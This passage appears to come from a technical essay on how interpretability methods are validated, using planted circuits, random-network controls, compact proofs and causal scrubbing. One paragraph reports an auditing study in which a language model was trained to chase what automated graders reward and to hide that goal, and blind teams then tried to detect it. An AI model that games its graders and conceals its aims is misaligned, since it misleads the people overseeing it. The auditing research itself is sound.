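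Both designs work because a single training run contains thousands of small treatments, one for each text or candidate token. They cannot estimate the effect of a choice that applies to the whole run, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. They also do not show which components store a memorised text.

### Known equations and cheap repetition

A researcher with the training code and data knows every equation of a training run and can change any part of it. The same is true of a trained network. But repeating a large model's training run is expensive, and this alone brings back interference between experiments, assumptions such as parallel trends, and the need to average over seeds.

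Being able to repeat training with little compute therefore seems to matter more than knowing the equations does by itself. Nobody can tell from the equation for a training step what a model would have learned from different texts. The equations help because a computer can run them again with one thing changed. He and colleagues' recurrent networks take little compute to train, so much of the advantage returns. Someone who doubted parallel trends or continuity could likewise test them by retraining a small model, but that would leave open whether they also hold for a large one, which is another network.

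## Checking methods on networks with known answers, and proving claims

When researchers report that a network uses three attention heads to choose a name, they have no known answer to check the claim against. They can run more interventions, but a fault in the method may affect the new results too. They can also use two checks that few sciences have. One is to build a network around a mechanism they chose and see whether the method finds it. The other is to prove something about a network's behaviour from its parameters.

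### Planting the answer

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Someone who compiles a list-sorting program knows what each component of the network does, because the compiler put it there. *Tracr* compares earlier interpretability research, which lacked such known answers to check against, to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape.

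Compiled networks are an easy test because they are much tidier than trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a second network to read a compiled network's parameters and write out the program, and nobody can do anything similar for a language model. The second network reproduced more than 30 percent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 percent of the programs it wrote did the same job as the original.

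*InterpBench* (2024) made planted mechanisms more realistic by training them into networks. The method reverses distributed alignment search. Each variable is assigned to particular heads and layers in advance, and training adjusts the network's parameters until swapped activations have the predicted effects. Training also penalises any effect of components outside the planted circuit. The collection has 85 networks based on compiled programs. Another network, with six layers of four heads each, contains a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2 on sentences like those about Mary and John.

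Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind on the same task for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used each method to score the importance of every connection, then calculated the chance that a random connection from the planted circuit scored higher than a random connection outside it. This chance is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

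The correct circuits in ordinary language models aren't known, so Mueller and colleagues instead measured how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. On their scale, 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's score. The mismatch in the table is the average distance from 1 across circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's connections.

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | Mismatch in GPT-2 (0 is best) | Mismatch in Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) |
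|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with values from matched inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, in steps between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, in steps between two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

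Even the best method ranked a connection outside the circuit above one inside it about one time in five. The worst result came from patching each connection separately, which is the exact calculation that attribution patching and EAP-IG estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of changing connections separately do not predict the effect of changing many together. Too few examples should push the result towards 0.5, not below it, so the second reason seems more likely. But random scores gave 0.44 on this one small network, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

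The methods also rank differently across the columns. Information flow routes, a method without interventions, keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input. It did as well as one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit, but far worse than that version on both language models. Only the planted circuit tests whether a method finds the connections that belong to a mechanism, which is a different task from finding a set that reproduces the behaviour.

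Results are much harder to interpret in the rest of the benchmark, where the correct answers are unknown. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when a model adds two-digit numbers. Distributed alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 65 percent in a Llama model, and results in a Gemma model were no better than chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or the models may add numbers without using it.

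Entrants in a later competition improved on the benchmark's first results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods helped find circuits, and nonlinear maps greatly improved the scores for finding variables. The gain from nonlinear maps would be more convincing on networks with planted variables, because a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm.

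Researchers can also plant a goal in a network. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would rate highly, and to hide this. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Four teams are too few to compare methods. The exercise can show whether investigators found the goal, but not whether they found the mechanism behind it, because researchers who plant a goal by training do not choose which components carry it.

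### Phantoms and simulated data

Hospitals check scanners with phantoms, which are objects of known size and composition, such as a plastic cylinder containing rods of known density. If the scanner gets the density of the rods wrong, nobody should trust it on a patient. If it gets them right, there is good reason to expect sensible readings from patients too, because X-rays obey the same physics in plastic and tissue. But a phantom doesn't breathe or move, so it can't reveal every problem.

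Nobody knows of a similar law connecting planted mechanisms to learned ones. In a compiled network each variable has its own place, whereas training may spread a variable over many units or build several backups for it. A method's failure on a planted mechanism is therefore more informative than its success. *Tracr* acknowledges that researchers will probably never compile a full language model, so this difference between test networks and trained ones is likely to remain.

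Statisticians have the same worry about simulated data. To test a new method for estimating a drug's effect, they can invent 10,000 patients for whom the true effect is 2 and see whether the method returns about 2. The result may not hold for real patients whose records differ from the simulation in ways that affect the estimate.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a method's success in one simulation may not even carry over to another. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, setting each to use the correct total number of directions and the correct number at once. They counted a known direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction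 was above 0.8.

When all the directions were equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much rarer than others, as researchers find in real models. TopK's recovery fell to 43 percent, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common directions. All four now accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, so one could not tell from this measure which had recovered the most.

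### Networks that have learned nothing

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs the test on samples without the virus. If these negative controls come out positive, a positive result from a patient means little. A network with random parameters is a natural negative control for a claim about what a trained network has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each. For every version, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each. They scored each description by showing a language model texts with certain tokens marked and asking it to judge from the description whether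 the marked tokens activated the feature.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random code each time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. The method can therefore give a negative result, but random parameters alone did not produce one.

A description that scores well on a random network can still be correct. Such a network turns the word "cat" into much the same numbers whenever it appears, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is correctly described as "active on the word cat". The score shows that the feature has a pattern people can describe, but not that training produced the pattern or that the network uses it. If 90 percent of features in trained networks and 85 percent in random ones pass some test, a pass raises the odds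 that a feature came from a trained network by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate a feature. A feature active only on "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The rise fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. However, the control with constantly changing codes had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone is not evidence of abstract features.

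Random networks do not always score well. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suspect that text is different because many of its concepts are tied to particular rare words. This possible difference is a reason to repeat the control for each new kind of data.

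Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder instead. In one baseline they fixed the directions at random values. In another they fixed the part that determines when each feature is active. In a third they let the directions change, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

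| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is an intervention, so intervening did not help to distinguish learned features from partly random ones. But the third baseline still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. The results show that these four measures aren't enough to confirm that a sparse autoencoder has found the right directions, but not that fully trained ones have found nothing.

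### Proving a bound from the parameters

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this would take too long for larger networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing a network's mechanism allows a shorter proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy over all 16,777,216 inputs was 99.92 percent.

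Gross and colleagues studied one of these networks and worked out that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.44 each time the number goes up by 1. They then confirmed that the other networks work the same way.

If the networks followed this rule perfectly, the proof would be very short. Suppose a network answers with the number that gets the most total attention. The hardest case is an input such as (9, 10, 9, 9), in which the largest number appears once and the other three are only 1 smaller. If each 9 gets 1 unit of attention, the 10 gets 3.44 units and the three 9s together get 3, so the network answers 10. Every other kind of input is easier, so this one comparison covers all 16.8 million inputs.

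The real networks follow the rule only approximately, so a proof has to allow for the deviations. Gross and colleagues do this by assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, whereas Li and Janson use the least harmful constant. If the network must still be right on 70 percent of inputs under the worst-case assumption, the explained part is enough to guarantee that accuracy, whatever the rest does.

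| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, without a better way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | About 2 million |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these small networks is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. For example, there is no need to check (5, 9, 2, 7) after checking inputs such as (5, 9, 5, 7) and (2, 9, 2, 7), which keep the largest number and the last one. The third proof also uses the rule about attention to handle many small numbers at once.

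The last two rows differ because worst cases can contradict each other. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1:

f = y

g = z − y

The sum is z, so it is never below 0. But if we minimize each part separately, we get 0 for f and −10 for g, and can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10. The first minimum occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. If we know that g depends mostly on y, we can move its average over z, which is ½ − y, from g to f. Then f becomes ½ and g becomes z − ½. Their lowest values are ½ and −½, so we can guarantee that the sum is at least 0. In the networks, a trick of this kind doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computing.

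A guarantee of this kind is about behaviour, and running the network on every input gives the best guarantee without any explanation. A good guarantee is evidence for a mechanism when its proof is short. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs, and those that used more of the explanation were generally shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that followed the attention rule more closely. A loose guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the proof may just overestimate the error from the parts it leaves out.

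### Why large networks still need experiments

Worst-case bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of 0.1, either up or down. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof that doesn't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer network. When they simplified three of its parameter tables separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up.

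The number of cases is another obstacle. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives more than 100 trillion ways to choose three tokens, so even a method that checks only combinations of three would be slow. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied also lacked the MLP layers that language models have. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any causal explanation of a network, and lists two papers that have used them since Gross and colleagues did. One of these, from 2024, is about small networks trained on group operations, which are still far simpler than a language model.

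A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as success. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is exact, but nobody can write a formula for "answers honestly". An experimenter can instead have people judge a sample of answers. Random sampling also works for a network of any size, though it may miss rare failures that a proof would cover.

### Causal scrubbing

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a way to test such claims by experiment. The researcher states a hypothesis about which information each part of the network carries. She replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same information. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

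Suppose we hypothesize that, in the network that adds three digits, units L hold the sum of the first two digits and units M hold the third. The base input is (1, 2, 3), so the answer is 6.

1. For L, pick a random input whose first two digits also add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 9).
2. For M, pick a random input whose third digit is also 3, such as (8, 8, 3).
3. Run the network on the base input with both sets of activations copied in. The answer should still be 6.
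4. Repeat with many base inputs and many random choices, and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

If L held only the first digit and M held the other two, the network would output 3 + 8 + 3 = 14 and the hypothesis would fail. In a larger network, one component may affect the output through several routes. Causal scrubbing can then give each route an activation from a different input, as path patching does, so researchers can test the hypothesis that a head matters only to one later head.

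A hypothesis is more likely to fail the test for leaving out information than for including unnecessary information. For example, the claim that every unit needs every detail of the input can never fail, because the only permitted replacement is the same input. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many replacements. Comparing averages can also hide errors, because the network may be right on 80 percent of inputs both before and after the replacements, but on different inputs.

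A hypothesis can pass even when it names a component that does nothing. Suppose the network ignores L and computes the whole sum in M. A researcher who claims that L supplies the sum of the first two digits and, to be safe, that M holds all three digits would see the right answer every time. She can expose the mistake with an interchange intervention that changes the sum of the first two digits. If L supplied that sum, copying L from (4, 0, 9) into (1, 2, 3) would change the answer from 6 to 7, but the answer stays at 6.
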